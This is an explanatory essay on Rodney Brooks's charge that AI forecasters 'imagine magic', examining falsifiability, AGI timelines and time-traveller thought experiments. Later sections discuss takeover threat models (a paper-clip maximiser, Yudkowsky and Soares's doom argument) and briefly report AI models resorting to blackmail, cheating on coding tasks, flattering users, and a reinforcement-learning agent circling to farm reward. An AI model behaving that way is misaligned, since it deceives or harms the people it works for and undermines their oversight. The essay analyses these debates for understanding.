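# Overestimating near-term AI and robotics, and the charge that forecasters imagine magic

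## What does it mean to say that AI forecasters imagine magic?

"Imagining magic" is the roboticist Rodney Brooks's name for the mistake of crediting a future machine with powers without stating their limits. No evidence can then count against the forecast. It is one of seven mistakes Brooks (2017) describes in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, an essay he posted on his website on 7 September. MIT Technology Review printed a shorter version a month later.

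Brooks was responding to two alarms from that summer, one of which was about work. MarketWatch had just published a prediction that robots would take half of today's jobs in 10 to 20 years. Similar predictions were common. MIT Technology Review's *Every study we could find on what automation will do to jobs* (2018) quoted one headline's prediction that robots would take as many as 800 million jobs in 13 years, and found that estimates in the studies behind such headlines varied wildly.

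The other alarm was about machines surpassing their makers. In July 2017 Elon Musk told a meeting of US state governors that AI was the biggest risk civilisation faces, and asked for regulation before it was too late. Two days later Brooks told an audience at MIT that people who issue such warnings "don't work in artificial intelligence themselves", according to Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation* (2017). That claim was too sweeping, since Brooks' own essay responds to an opponent who had argued for the danger at one of the field's main research conferences, and says that AI researchers also make the mistakes he lists.

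### The forecasts and their vocabulary

The first of the essay's four targets is the forecast of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a machine that can handle about as wide a range of intellectual tasks as a person can. Brooks also requires autonomous agents that "operate much like beings in the world" and persist from one task to the next. The difference matters when judging whether AGI is near, because a program could do most of the work of an office and still not meet his definition. He thinks AGI is possible in principle but much further off than most commentators say.

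Brooks's next target is the Singularity, the idea that a machine will one day be better than people at AI research and will keep improving itself until nobody can say what happens afterwards. The result would be a superintelligence, a machine far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Brooks also criticizes fears about what such machines would do. Some people fear a machine whose goals do not match human values. The stock example is a machine that only wants to make paper clips and turns all the matter it can reach into them. Others, especially film-makers, imagine machines that come to dislike people and set out to destroy them.

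Brooks's 2017 essay does not mention large language models. These are programs that learn from vast quantities of text to predict what comes next, and can therefore answer questions, hold a conversation or write computer code. ChatGPT, the best-known product built on one, came out five years after the essay. When Brooks called the AI of 2017 "incredibly narrow", he was thinking of programs that labeled photographs or played the board game Go. His description of AI is now out of date, though the reasoning he based on it may or may not be.

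In the philosophy of science, a claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be false. "By 2030 a robot will be helping elderly people in and out of bed" is falsifiable, since anyone can check in 2030. "A superintelligence will find a way round any obstacle" is not, because whatever obstacle a doubter names, the reply can be that the machine will get round that too. Brooks complains that debates about AI keep ending in claims of this second kind. When he raises a difficulty, his opponents tell him that he does not understand how powerful the machine will be. He compares them to Isaac Newton holding an iPhone, unable to guess what it cannot do, and says that such forecasts rest on faith.

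### Brooks's experience and his interests

Brooks knows from experience how long robots take to build. He earned a doctorate in computer science at Stanford in 1981 and joined the MIT faculty in 1984. According to MIT CSAIL's *Rodney Brooks*, he directed the university's AI laboratory and then its larger successor from 1997 to 2007. In 1990 he co-founded iRobot, which released the Roomba vacuum cleaner in 2002. In 2008 he founded Rethink Robotics, which made robots to work alongside people, and he was still in charge of its technology when he wrote the essay.

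Rethink closed in October 2018, thirteen months after the essay. *Quote of the day by iRobot co-founder Rodney Brooks* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) recounts that iRobot, whose board Brooks had left in 2011, filed for bankruptcy in December 2025 and passed to a Chinese firm, Shenzhen Picea Robotics. Brooks is now chief technology officer of Robust AI, which he founded in 2019 with Anthony Jules. Its robot, Carter, looks like a utility cart. *Helping robots fit into the human workplace* (Winn, 2026) describes it carrying goods around warehouses and factories while people push it, steer it or cut across its path.

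So he has a commercial stake in these questions, in more than one way. He sells robots, so he gains if the public stays calm about them. Motherboard pointed out years ago that he was telling everybody to relax about AI even though he had founded the company behind Baxter, a robot that seemed to have no function except to put people out of work. The robots he sells are carts on wheels, so he also gains if investors lose faith in humanoid robots, which have a roughly human form, usually with arms, hands and two legs. The Los Angeles Times' *A leading roboticist punctures the hype about self-driving cars* (2026) shows him trying to weaken that faith. His commercial stake is a reason to check his facts, but it doesn't make his arguments wrong. He has made some of the checking easy by publishing dated predictions in 2018 and scoring them in public every year since.

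### The seven errors

In Brooks's order, people who forecast AI and robotics go wrong in these ways:

1. Over- and underestimating: they expect too much of a new technology in the short run and too little in the long run, a pattern that goes by the name of Amara's law.
2. Imagining magic: they credit a distant technology with powers that have no stated limit.
3. Performance versus competence: they see a machine succeed at one task and assume that it has the wider ability of a person who could do the same.
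4. Suitcase words: they hear a word such as "learning", which covers many different abilities, and suppose that the machine has them all.
5. Exponentials: they take a spell of rapid improvement for a law of nature and extend the curve, though such growth stops when it meets a physical limit or when customers want no more.
6. Hollywood scenarios: they drop one astonishing machine into a world that is otherwise just like today's.
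7. Speed of deployment: they expect machines to spread as fast as a software update, although owners keep old equipment running for decades.

Most of the seven errors involve getting a date wrong or reading too much into a result. Imagining magic is odder because it concerns whether a forecast could ever be shown to be wrong. A forecaster could commit the other six errors together and still make a prediction specific enough for events to contradict.

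Brooks recommends the list of errors as a test for pundits, and adds that in his experience "one can always find two or three or four of these problems" in what they say. But if every forecast fails the test, failing it does little to help a reader decide which forecasts to disbelieve. Readers instead have to check particular claims for each error separately.

### Hollywood scenarios

The sixth error is named after science fiction films in which the world is the same as today except for one new thing. That premise is reasonable for a film about aliens, who could arrive at any time, but Brooks thinks it is absurd for technology. In *Bicentennial Man*, a walking, talking robot serves a family breakfast while the father reads a printed newspaper. In *Blade Runner*, an example Brooks takes from the economist Tim Harford, a detective uses a coin-operated pay phone to call a robot who is almost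 indistinguishable from a woman. The writers imagined a machine that could see, talk and act like a person, but did not consider what else people would have invented by then.

Brooks finds the same failure of imagination in people who fear misaligned or hostile machines. They imagine a superintelligence suddenly appearing in today's world. He argues that by the time anyone can build one, people will have had long experience with many lesser machines. He expects arrogant, unpleasant machines first, then annoying ones, then grumpy ones, then machines somewhat less intelligent and less belligerent than the evil superintelligence. At every stage, he says, people will change the machines and their surroundings to suit. He accepts that there may be "challenges" but doesn't think they will come as a shock. In a 2018 interview with Econlib, he said "We won't let it go that way" and that nobody builds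 a 747 in the backyard by accident.

The films show well enough that a forecaster who changes one thing and keeps everything else the same will get the future wrong, but they don't support the further claim that everything else will change in time to help. That would happen only if the troublesome machines came well before the dangerous ones, people noticed them, and somebody acted.

A reader who commented under the original essay attacked this weak point, arguing that inertia cannot guarantee gradual change. Within about five years, the reader wrote, programs that learn from data had displaced decades of work in computer vision and machine translation. Space.com's *Elon Musk: Regulate AI Before Robots Start 'Killing People'* (2017) reports that Musk had given the governors a similar warning about the public's response. He said that people will not know how to react until they see robots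 killing people in the street, and that by then regulation may come too late.

Brooks replied to the reader that on such reasoning nobody could ever refute a claim of enormous risk, however thin the evidence for it. He said there were data for global warming and none for superintelligent machines. His demand for evidence is fair, but it doesn't answer the question of speed, and there his own essay supports the reader's case. In the section on exponentials, Brooks describes the success of deep learning, the technique behind most of today's AI, as a sudden jump that nobody had predicted, and he expects there may be more. If there are, the period of merely annoying machines could be short.

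Brooks's argument that merely bad-tempered machines would come before ones that hate people has another gap. It has some force against the fear of hateful machines, but the paper-clip machine doesn't hate anyone. It would not pass through a grumpy stage, so any warning it gave would have to take another form. The disagreement is about how much time would separate the first machines that cause serious trouble from machines that people could no longer correct. Brooks doesn't estimate that time, so his reassurance is nearly as hard to test as the fear it answers.

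### Capability, deployment and economic effect

Much of the disagreement over forecasts comes from confusing three things that happen at different times: capability (what a system can do), deployment (how widely people use it) and economic effect (how that use changes wages, prices and the number of jobs). In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026), Brooks says that a research idea needs ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. He says software then typically needs twenty years or more to spread, hardware needs longer, and a technology reshapes the world's economy only after more than fifty years of use at scale. These are rules of thumb based on cases he picked himself, and he is dismissive of the suggestion that the intervals may be shrinking, but the distinction between the three holds even if his numbers are wrong.

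An episode from Rodney Brooks's own career shows how a forecast can be right about what a robot will be able to do but wrong about whether people will use it. In the 1990s iRobot built a robot that could sweep, wet-clean and polish the floors of shops without an operator. Until then, cleaners had pushed a separate machine for each job. Someone could have correctly predicted that such a robot would be built, but no one adopted it. iRobot also licensed the three-in-one design for a machine that a person pushed. That version reached the market and needed a third of the labour, so much of the saving came without automation.

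Readers often mistake one kind of forecast for another, as with the jobs story that annoyed Brooks. Visual Capitalist's *Visualizing the Jobs Lost to Automation* explains that the story's chart applied probabilities from Frey and Osborne (2013), *The Future of Employment*, to US jobs in 2016. Those probabilities concerned whether machines could do the jobs, and Frey and Osborne wrote that they made no attempt to estimate how many jobs machines would actually take over. Osborne and Frey (2018), in *Automation and the future of work*, protested that the study "wasn't even a prediction" and gave no pace for automation. But readers had some reason to see it as a prediction, because in 2013 Frey and Osborne did write "perhaps a decade or two" and invited readers to treat the probabilities as a rough timeline.

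Brooks's essay leaves two questions open. The first is whether the charge of imagining magic is a sound argument, that is, whether a forecast is worthless if the forecaster cannot say where a machine's powers end. The second is whether forecasts of AI and robotics have in fact been too optimistic, which can be checked against the record. A yes to one does not imply a yes to the other. Russ Roberts, who interviewed Brooks for Econlib and found talk of limitless machines as irritating as he did, still suggested to him that the people who talk that way "could be right". Forecasters can also be too optimistic year after year without imagining magic, for example by underestimating how long it takes to make a robot hand work, and the same people may turn out to be too cautious about how well a program can do mathematics.

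## Is the argument about magic sound?

Brooks's argument about magic builds on the third of three laws that the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke formulated between 1962 and 1973: "Any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic." Clarke's first law is that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something possible is almost certainly right, while one who calls something impossible is very probably wrong. His second is that people can only find the limits of the possible by going a little way past them.

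### Newton and the iPhone

Brooks imagines a time machine that brings Isaac Newton from the late 17th century to the present-day chapel of Trinity College, Cambridge. The chapel was already a hundred years old in Newton's time, so he might not notice at once that anything had changed. Someone hands him an iPhone with its screen glowing, then plays him an undatable film of the English countryside and some church music he knows. Next, they show him his own annotated copy of the 500-odd-page *Principia* on the phone and teach him to zoom in by pinching the screen.

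Newton had split white light into colours with a prism and put it back together, explained gravity, and invented calculus. Brooks thinks he would still be unable to give even a rough account of what the phone was. Newton never managed to separate chemistry from alchemy and took a serious interest in the occult, so he would probably have classed the phone as occult.

Next Newton sees that the phone can light up a dark corner, take photographs, record sound, magnify things, serve as a mirror, do arithmetic at great speed and count his steps. He might expect it to work forever, as a prism does. Michael Faraday's discoveries about electricity lay more than a century ahead, so Newton would have no reason to expect a flat battery. Since the phone gives light without fire, he might also think it could turn lead into gold.

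In the original version, Brooks also asks whether Newton would guess, correctly, that he could use the phone to talk to people anywhere in the world. In the version that MIT Technology Review printed, somebody shows Newton that the phone can do this, so only wrong guesses remain on the list. The original is fairer, because a person who doesn't understand a device can expect too little of it as well as too much. A cautious Newton who refused to believe in worldwide conversation without proof would have been wrong about a phone's main use.

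### The argument in steps

Brooks then applies the story to AGI. He doesn't number his steps, but they run roughly like this:

1. Nobody understands how AGI would work.
2. If nobody understands how a machine would work, nobody knows its limits.
3. If nobody knows a machine's limits, nobody can rule out any power that someone claims for it.
4. If nobody can rule out a power, no evidence could count against the claim that the machine will have it.
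5. A claim that no evidence could count against rests on faith, and people should not rely on it.

Step 1 was reasonable in 2017, though Brooks overstates it. He writes that we have no idea whether AGI can even exist, although he thinks it is possible in principle. He also told a commenter that people are machines made of biomolecules, so there is a working example of human-level intelligence, though none of superintelligence. We know more now than we did in 2017. Millions of people use general-purpose AI programs every day, and anyone can see where the programs fail, although the engineers who build them can't fully explain how they work inside.

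Step 2 is false as it stands. Newton was an experimenter, and he could have left the phone on overnight, found it dead in the morning, and learned one of its most important limits without knowing anything about electricity. People can also work out some limits from general laws of physics and mathematics, which apply even to machines that nobody has designed yet. Brooks does this himself when he writes that "Nothing in the universe is without limit." All that remains of the step is the weaker claim that someone who doesn't understand a machine will probably miss some of its limits. In one respect, though, the story is too kind to forecasters, because people arguing about AGI in 2017 had no such machine to test.

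Whether step 3 holds depends on what "rule out" means. Newton could not have proved that the phone was unable to make gold. But light without fire was a poor reason to think it could, since glow-worms also give light without fire and don't make gold. He could therefore have bet heavily against it, and most practical decisions need only that degree of confidence.

The serious mistake is in step 4, which treats a claim that people can't rule out beforehand as one that no evidence could count against afterwards. Both of Newton's wrong guesses are easy to test. He could wait a day or two to see whether the phone runs forever. To see whether it makes gold, he could put some lead next to it and then assay the lead, which Newton, who later ran the Royal Mint, would have known how to do. He might not understand either result, but both would refute him. So Brooks's own examples show that a person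 who is completely baffled by a technology can still make falsifiable claims about it.

A claim becomes unfalsifiable because of how people word and defend it. Suppose Newton predicts that the phone will turn lead into gold, and when it fails, he says it only works for the pure of heart. He has now protected his claim from the test. Opponents who answered Brooks's objections by appealing to AGI's power were doing much the same, and he is right that this is not an argument. But his complaint is about that way of arguing, and it doesn't apply to everyone who makes a forecast about a machine they can't explain.

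It is also hard to tell how many of Brooks's opponents argued that way. He told a commenter that a TED talk by the writer Sam Harris had partly inspired the charge of magic. He said he had noted six fundamental errors in the talk but doubted he would write them up. The only opponent he quotes at any length, whom he does not name, describes the paper-clip machine using up "all available mass in the reachable universe". The claim is extravagant, but it has a limit, since "reachable" excludes most of the universe.

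### How much gold?

Brooks's example of lead and gold is useful in a way he didn't intend, because physicists can now turn lead into gold. On 8 May 2025, physicists on the ALICE experiment at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva, announced that they had measured the change (ALICE Collaboration, *ALICE detects the transformation of lead into gold at the LHC*, 2025). A physicist quoted by Gibney (2025) says the change had already been observed at an older CERN accelerator between 2002 and 2004.

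The LHC sends beams of lead nuclei past each other at 99.999993% of the speed of light. Most of the nuclei miss each other. But each nucleus has 82 protons, which give it a strong electromagnetic field, and its speed flattens that field into a thin disc. The field acts on a nucleus passing close by like a short burst of photons. If the nucleus absorbs one, it may start to oscillate and eject a few protons and neutrons. If it loses three protons, it has 79 left, which makes it a gold nucleus.

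The ALICE Collaboration (2024), in *Proton emission in ultraperipheral Pb–Pb collisions at √sNN=5.02 TeV*, inferred gold indirectly, from events in which three protons came out. Detectors 112.5 metres from the collision point counted the ejected particles. The measurement is uncertain by about a third, but such events appear to be roughly as common as direct collisions between nuclei, which are the main purpose of lead beams at the LHC.

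By that standard the LHC makes gold all the time, though none that a jeweller could use. According to CERN's *ALICE detects the conversion of lead into gold at the LHC*, the four main experiments produced about 86 billion gold nuclei between 2015 and 2018, totalling 29 picograms (trillionths of a gram). The nuclei hit the beam pipe or other equipment and broke up within a tiny fraction of a second. Collisions at ALICE produce at most about 89,000 gold nuclei a second, and at that rate it would take around a billion years to make one gram, even if the gold lasted.

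An alchemist who predicted in 1700 that a machine would one day turn lead into gold was therefore correct, but would have lost money by stockpiling lead. The prediction didn't include an amount, a rate or a cost, so it could come true without being useful to anyone who wanted gold. This doesn't undermine Brooks's point, because he only asked about a phone. But people who used "lead into gold" as a byword for the impossible were wrong.

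Many claims about superintelligence also don't say how much it will do or how quickly. "It will cure disease" would be true of a machine that cured one rare illness after forty years of clinical trials, and also of one that cured every illness in a month. People who argue about the sentence can't tell how much they disagree, if at all, until someone supplies numbers.

### What follows from not knowing the limits

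Even with its steps repaired, the argument supports only the conclusion that nobody knows all the limits of a future machine. It doesn't show that the machine has no limits, as enthusiasts are tempted to conclude, or that the claims about it are false, as sceptics are.

Brooks is good at catching enthusiasts when they treat the unknown as unlimited, but he is less careful about assuming that something unknown won't happen. Near the start of the essay he writes that mistaken predictions lead to "fear of things that are not going to happen". That is a forecast, and the argument about magic doesn't support it. The support would have to come from other evidence, such as how slowly factories replace their equipment or how often AI researchers have promised too much. Those reasons could be good, but they don't depend on whether anyone has exaggerated the powers of a superintelligence.

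Two years before Brooks wrote about Newton, critics had already caught him moving from ignorance about AI's future to confidence about it. In an essay called *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat*, he told readers to relax. He cited a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions, all made since 1950, about when human-level AI would arrive. Experts' predictions looked no different from other people's, and the predictions tended strongly to put the arrival 15 to 25 years away, whenever they were made. Brooks concluded that no one knows and that people just guess. He then said that if we were "spectacularly lucky" the next thirty years would bring AI with the intentionality of a lizard.

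The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, replied in January 2015 with *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*. The reply quotes Sotala, whose study Brooks had used. Sotala found it curious that Brooks said nobody knew when human-level AI would come and then, in the next paragraph, was very confident that it was too far off to worry about.

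MIRI used flight as its example. A well-informed person in 1850 knew of many failed attempts to build heavier-than-air flying machines and had good grounds to doubt that anyone would succeed within 60 years. But they had no good grounds to say that success was centuries away, because saying so with confidence would require a fairly good understanding of flight. MIRI did not claim that AGI was near, and allowed that people in 2015 might be in the position of someone in 1750 instead. It also agreed with Brooks that faster computers would not produce AGI by themselves.

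This objection also applies to the 2017 essay. Brooks says in it that the properties of AGI are "completely unknown", but also that a program clever enough to subvert human society, yet unable to understand the trouble it was causing people, could never exist "in any version of the real world". If he knows as little about AGI as he says, he can't know that such a program is impossible. A reader told him that he needed to give an argument for this claim. Brooks answered that a machine could only take everything from people by tricking them, and that to do so it would have to understand what they want and need. The reader accepted this but replied that the machine still need not care.

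Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum extend this idea in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. They argue that people may be unable to predict what a system much more intelligent than themselves will do, in which case nobody can predict the results of AGI. This would undermine both confident warnings of catastrophe and Brooks's confidence that people will adjust to each new generation of machines.

Brooks's best answer is about the burden of proof. He told the reader who had brought up global warming that people can imagine all sorts of horrible futures, and that they must at some point separate science fiction from reality or be "frozen by fears". This is a sensible rule for deciding which worries deserve attention. Someone who says that a machine will have a certain power should give a reason, while someone who merely doubts it doesn't have to. But when Brooks says "far, far further away" than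 the pundits think, he is making a forecast too, and he needs evidence for it. He has some, since researchers overestimated AI in the 1960s and again in the 1980s, but it concerns dates and has little bearing on the charge that forecasters imagine magic.

Clarke's first law, that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible is very probably wrong, gives another reason to be careful with the word "never". Brooks was eminent and in his sixties when he wrote the essay, and he admits that he should "probably be wary" of the law. But he calls AGI distant, not impossible, and the law doesn't cover predictions about timing. It does apply to his "never" about the paper-clip machine, but it is weak evidence against it, because the law is an adage rather than a statistic and eminent scientists are sometimes right that a thing is impossible, as they are about perpetual motion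 machines.

### Claims that nobody can test yet

"Someone will one day build a flying machine" was true in 1850, although no failed attempt could have refuted it. Success can confirm a prediction that has no date, but no amount of waiting can refute it. A single flight would refute "Nobody will ever build one", though nothing could finally confirm it. A sceptic who says "never" therefore deserves credit for risking being proved wrong, a risk that an enthusiast who says "one day" avoids, but this has no bearing on which of them is right.

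Brooks could accept all this and still say that an untestable claim is useless. People can invent any number of such claims, many of which contradict each other, and nobody can prepare for them all. We need some reason to take one more seriously than the rest. It is hard to say what sort of reason is good enough, and in particular whether it has to come from observation.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) insists on observable evidence. Its three authors founded Mechanize, which works on automating jobs, so they too have a commercial interest in the outcome. They are replying to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, the institute that had told Brooks to be less sure of himself. In 2015 MIRI was expressing uncertainty about when AGI would come, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares are confident about what happens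 afterwards. They argue that AI trained by anything like present methods will end up with preferences very different from human ones, and that once it is more powerful than people it will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

Barnett and colleagues call Yudkowsky and Soares's whole approach "more theology than science". They say the theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" unless it makes predictions about the weaker systems that would come before a hostile superintelligence. They agree that it would be unreasonable to ask for evidence from a superintelligence that already exists. But they find mostly parables in the book. The chapter with the main argument has about 800 words of conversation between two aliens and over 1,400 words of stories about an imaginary AI company. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its real aims, because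 its makers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could equally suspect that a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone.

Barnett and colleagues' charge that the theory is unfalsifiable is close to Brooks's, though he objected mainly to unlimited powers and they object mainly to hidden motives. Yudkowsky and Soares list cases that they think support their theory, including AI models that resorted to blackmail, cheated on coding tasks or flattered users excessively. Barnett and colleagues answer that these are very human failings and so count against a theory of alien motives. They may be right, but if present-day behaviour counts against the theory, then it is falsifiable, which weakens their charge. They can sustain the charge that its defenders keep reinterpreting it after the event, which is again a complaint about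 how people argue.

Pessimists have a good answer to the charge. They say that nobody can call a theory untestable without saying what they are comparing it with. Suppose a pessimist and an optimist both expect AI to become steadily more capable, and to behave well most of the time, until it is strong enough to overpower people. They disagree only about what it does then. Everything that happens before that point fits both views, so the optimist's view is exactly as untestable as the pessimist's. The standard rule for updating on evidence gives the same result:

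new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the pessimist is right ÷ probability of the evidence if the optimist is right)

Suppose an onlooker puts the odds that the pessimist is right at 1 to 4, then sees good behaviour that was 90% likely under both views. The odds stay at 1 to 4 because the two probabilities are equal. If the behaviour had been only 60% likely under the pessimist's view, the odds would be multiplied by 60/90, or two thirds, and fall to 1 to 6. Evidence can count against a view without contradicting it.

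So it is a mistake to reject the pessimist's view as untestable and then accept the optimist's by default. But if the evidence so far is neutral, it doesn't support the certainty in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Their confidence has to come entirely from theoretical arguments, as does the optimist's. Anyone who has become more pessimistic because of what recent AI systems have done can't call the evidence neutral. If those observations raised their confidence, different observations would have lowered it, and they should be able to say which.

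Pessimists sometimes add that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it. Nobody can say when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, yet it will almost certainly have decayed within an hour. But physicists know this because they have repeatedly measured half-lives over short periods. An astronomer who predicts that an asteroid will hit the Earth can also say where to point a telescope to see it next week. People who have strong knowledge of an outcome usually know something about the path to it, so it is fair to ask pessimists for predictions about the path, and to give their view less credence if they have none that their rivals don't share.

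The last condition matters because a prediction that everyone makes is no evidence for anyone's theory. Barnett and colleagues' essay also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a commenter disputed that MIRI deserved credit for foreseeing how AI systems now misbehave. The commenter pointed to *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), which describes a program that was rewarded for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but, through an oversight, not penalised for riding away. The program rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres from where it started, and collected the reward on each lap. Researchers therefore knew about this kind of failure before MIRI existed.

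Another commenter defended the pessimists' use of theory, writing that "Logical chains and structural arguments are still valid epistemic tools." The commenter argued that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable, so people who demand examples today are asking for something the theory predicts they won't find. This is a reasonable defence of the possibility of such behaviour, but a long chain of argument can fail at any step, and the commenter gave no way to check the steps. The commenter also complained that when researchers do produce the behaviour in an experiment, people dismiss it as artificial. Where that happens, the sceptics are protecting their view from evidence. An experiment may be too artificial to count, but a sceptic who says so should be able to describe one that would count.

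## What can stories about time travellers tell a forecaster?

The story of Newton and his iPhone is one of many time-transport arguments made by writers on technology. These thought experiments move a person or a machine to another period to show what people can or cannot foresee. Brooks has told at least three such stories, each with a different moral. Other writers have used the same device to argue that progress is speeding up, or that it has slowed down.

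### Brooks's other travellers

Thirty years before he wrote about Newton, Brooks told a story about time travellers in *Intelligence without representation*, a paper he wrote in 1987 and published in 1991. It is the 1890s, and artificial flight is a glamorous subject. A time machine takes a group of flight researchers to the 1980s for a few hours, which they spend entirely in the passenger cabin of a Boeing 747. They return knowing that flight is possible on a grand scale and try to copy what they saw. They soon make good progress on reclining seats and double-glazed windows, and they think they will be close to achieving flight once they work out how to make plastics.

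The project then goes further astray. The people building the seats use solid steel. Someone mutters that hollow tubes would be lighter, but the others reply that weight can't matter much if something as huge as that plane could fly. They also give up on aerodynamics, because none of the fellow passengers they asked knew anything about it.

Brooks infers that people who see only the outside of a finished machine will misjudge what makes it work. He was criticising AI researchers who tried to program the most conspicuous human abilities, such as expert reasoning, before they had built anything that could find its way around a room. His travellers are right that large aeroplanes are possible, but wrong about how to build them and probably about how long it will take, since the first 747 did not fly until 1969.

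Experts can also misjudge a machine from their own time. In *A Talk by Rodney Brooks*, an interview from the late 1990s, Brooks recalls how colleagues received his first robot. Other mobile robots would compute for 15 minutes, move a couple of feet and compute again, while his wandered about without hitting anything, using a tiny on-board processor. When he presented it at a seminar in France, two senior researchers at the back asked each other why this young man was throwing away his career. Others said it was a parlour trick that wouldn't work anywhere else. Brooks is recounting his own vindication, but unlike a story about time travellers, his account concerns a real event.

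In the same interview Brooks imagines a visit to the Moore School at the University of Pennsylvania around 1950. Engineers there have spent four years and 4 million dollars on ENIAC, an early electronic computer with 18,000 vacuum tubes. The visitor tells them that in less than fifty years a computer just as powerful will cost 40 cents. They ask what people will use it for, and the visitor says "Oh, to tell the time." So once a technology is cheap, people may use it mostly for things its inventors would think frivolous.

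Brooks told this story to defend some frivolous-sounding predictions of his own. He expected robotics to reach consumers within a very few years, through toys. He suggested a stereo that adjusts its balance as the listener moves, a vanity mirror that turns to follow a face, and a guard for a child's bedroom that shoots intruders with a water pistol. He was right that robots would soon enter ordinary homes, and his own company's Roomba was one of them. But the Roomba does a chore, and the mirror and the water-pistol guard never caught on. The engineers' laughter would have been a poor reason to reject the digital watch, but being laughed at doesn't make a prediction like the mirror more likely to come true.

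### The air conditioner in the eleventh century

In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) imagines sending a drawing back in time instead of a person. Someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house might think of bringing in river water to run over a surface. If they saw a sketch of an air conditioner, without a demonstration or explanation, they would not recognise it as a clever solution, because they don't know the facts that make it one. In an air conditioner, a liquid evaporates at low pressure in pipes inside the house and absorbs heat. An electric compressor then squeezes the vapour, which condenses outdoors and releases the heat. To predict cold air from the drawing, a person would have to know how pressure affects evaporation and that electricity can drive a motor.

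Someone who knows more than you may have a plan that you would not recognise as good even if you saw it. Yudkowsky applies this inference to machines more intelligent than people, though he does not think it holds everywhere. In noughts and crosses, even a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy, because people can play that game perfectly too.

Yudkowsky still thinks people can predict some things about such a machine. In the *Full Transcript* of his interview with the podcast Bankless, he uses chess to illustrate the pessimists' argument that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it. He can't predict the moves of Stockfish, a chess program far better than he is, but he can predict that it will beat him. Similarly, the eleventh-century householder could have predicted a cool house without understanding the drawing, if something other than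 the drawing gave them good reason to think that whoever drew it was competent and wanted the house cool.

### Has change sped up or slowed down?

In *The AI Revolution*, the blogger Tim Urban (2015) uses a time traveller to argue that change is accelerating. He imagines bringing a man from 1750 to the present. The man sees cars racing along a highway, talks to people who were across the ocean earlier that day, watches sport from 1,000 miles away, listens to a fifty-year-old musical performance and plays with a smartphone. Urban writes that the man would be so overwhelmed that he "might actually die", whereas someone brought from 1500 to 1750 would be shocked by many things but would survive.

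To shock a visitor to death, the man from 1750 would have to fetch someone from about 12,000 BC, before farming. That person would have to go back more than 100,000 years to find someone who had never seen fire or heard language. Urban calls the interval needed for such a shock a Die Progress Unit. It shrinks from over 100,000 years to about 12,000 and then to a couple of hundred, and he infers that progress keeps getting faster, so the next shock will come sooner. Following the futurist Ray Kurzweil, he suggests that people might be as stunned by 2030 as his traveller was by 2015.

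Even if we accept the three intervals, we can't use them to date the next shock. The interval shrank by a factor of about 8 the first time and about 45 the second. If the latest interval, 265 years, shrank by a factor of 8, the next shock would come in the late 2040s, while a factor of 45 would have put it in 2021. Someone arriving today from 2015 would be amazed to hold a long conversation with a computer program, but could still cook dinner and catch a bus.

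Nobody has measured the unit either, though there are a few rough historical tests. In 1911 Ishi, the last survivor of the Yahi people, walked out of the hills of northern California, where he had spent most of his life in hiding. He went to live in a museum in San Francisco, and anthropologists who worked with him reported that the crowds impressed him more than the tall buildings did. He had seen trains from a distance and picked up scraps of metal and glass, so the modern world was not entirely new to him, but he adapted much better than Urban's story would suggest.

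The economist Paul Krugman reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that everyday life changed more in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries than it has since. In a conversation with the science fiction writer Charles Stross, quoted in *Krugman and Stross* (2009), he says a modern person who walked into a 1950s kitchen would find it a little pokey but would know what to do. A person from the 1950s would be unhappy in a kitchen from 1909 but might just manage, while a person from 1909 would be hopeless in one from 1859.

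Krugman (2016) used the comparison again when he reviewed *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* by the economist Robert Gordon. A modern visitor to a city apartment of the 1940s would miss television and the internet, but would find indoor plumbing, a gas range, electric lights, a refrigerator and a telephone. The comparison between 1940 and 1870 did not require time travel, because homes of the 1870 kind still existed in the rural South, and city people who walked into them were horrified. Krugman takes from Gordon the idea that the years from 1870 to 1940 show what a real transformation looks like, and that people should measure any claim about present progress against them.

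Gordon's case doesn't depend on how a time traveller would react to a kitchen. NBER's *The New Economy in Historic Perspective* summarises an earlier paper in which he drew on economic analysis and historical research, and doubted that computers and the internet would match the great inventions behind the rapid growth of American productivity between 1910 and 1970. Productivity statistics have their own problems, but they cover the whole economy rather than a single room chosen by the storyteller.

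Krugman's comparison depends on his choice of room, as his critics noticed. In Marginal Revolution's *The Kitchen Test* (2011), the economist Tyler Cowen endorsed the comparison and said he cooked quite happily in a 1950s kitchen. He also quoted the economic historian Alexander Field, who could find only three revolutionary kitchen appliances in eight decades: the dishwasher, the waste disposer and the microwave oven. *The Office Test* (2011), published the same day, moved the visitor to an office, where most of the change came after 1957. Offices in 1918 and 1957 would both have had desks, typewriters, slide rules and telephones, but by 2011 there was a computer on the desk.

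Even within the kitchen, people disagreed about what to count. The political blog Balloon Juice reports the journalist Megan McArdle's reply that kitchens of 1953 had no drip coffee machines, food processors or blenders, but disputes her list. It agrees that electric drip machines arrived later, but points out that a different kind of electric coffee maker was already common. Neither side counts changes in the food itself, though some American families in the 1950s still went half the year without fresh vegetables. And when people eat out or order in, much of the new cooking equipment is in restaurants, where a visitor to the home won't see it. The date of the big change also depends on the country. Many houses in rural Ireland had neither electricity nor running water in the mid-1950s, so the transformation that Krugman places before 1940 came to them decades later.

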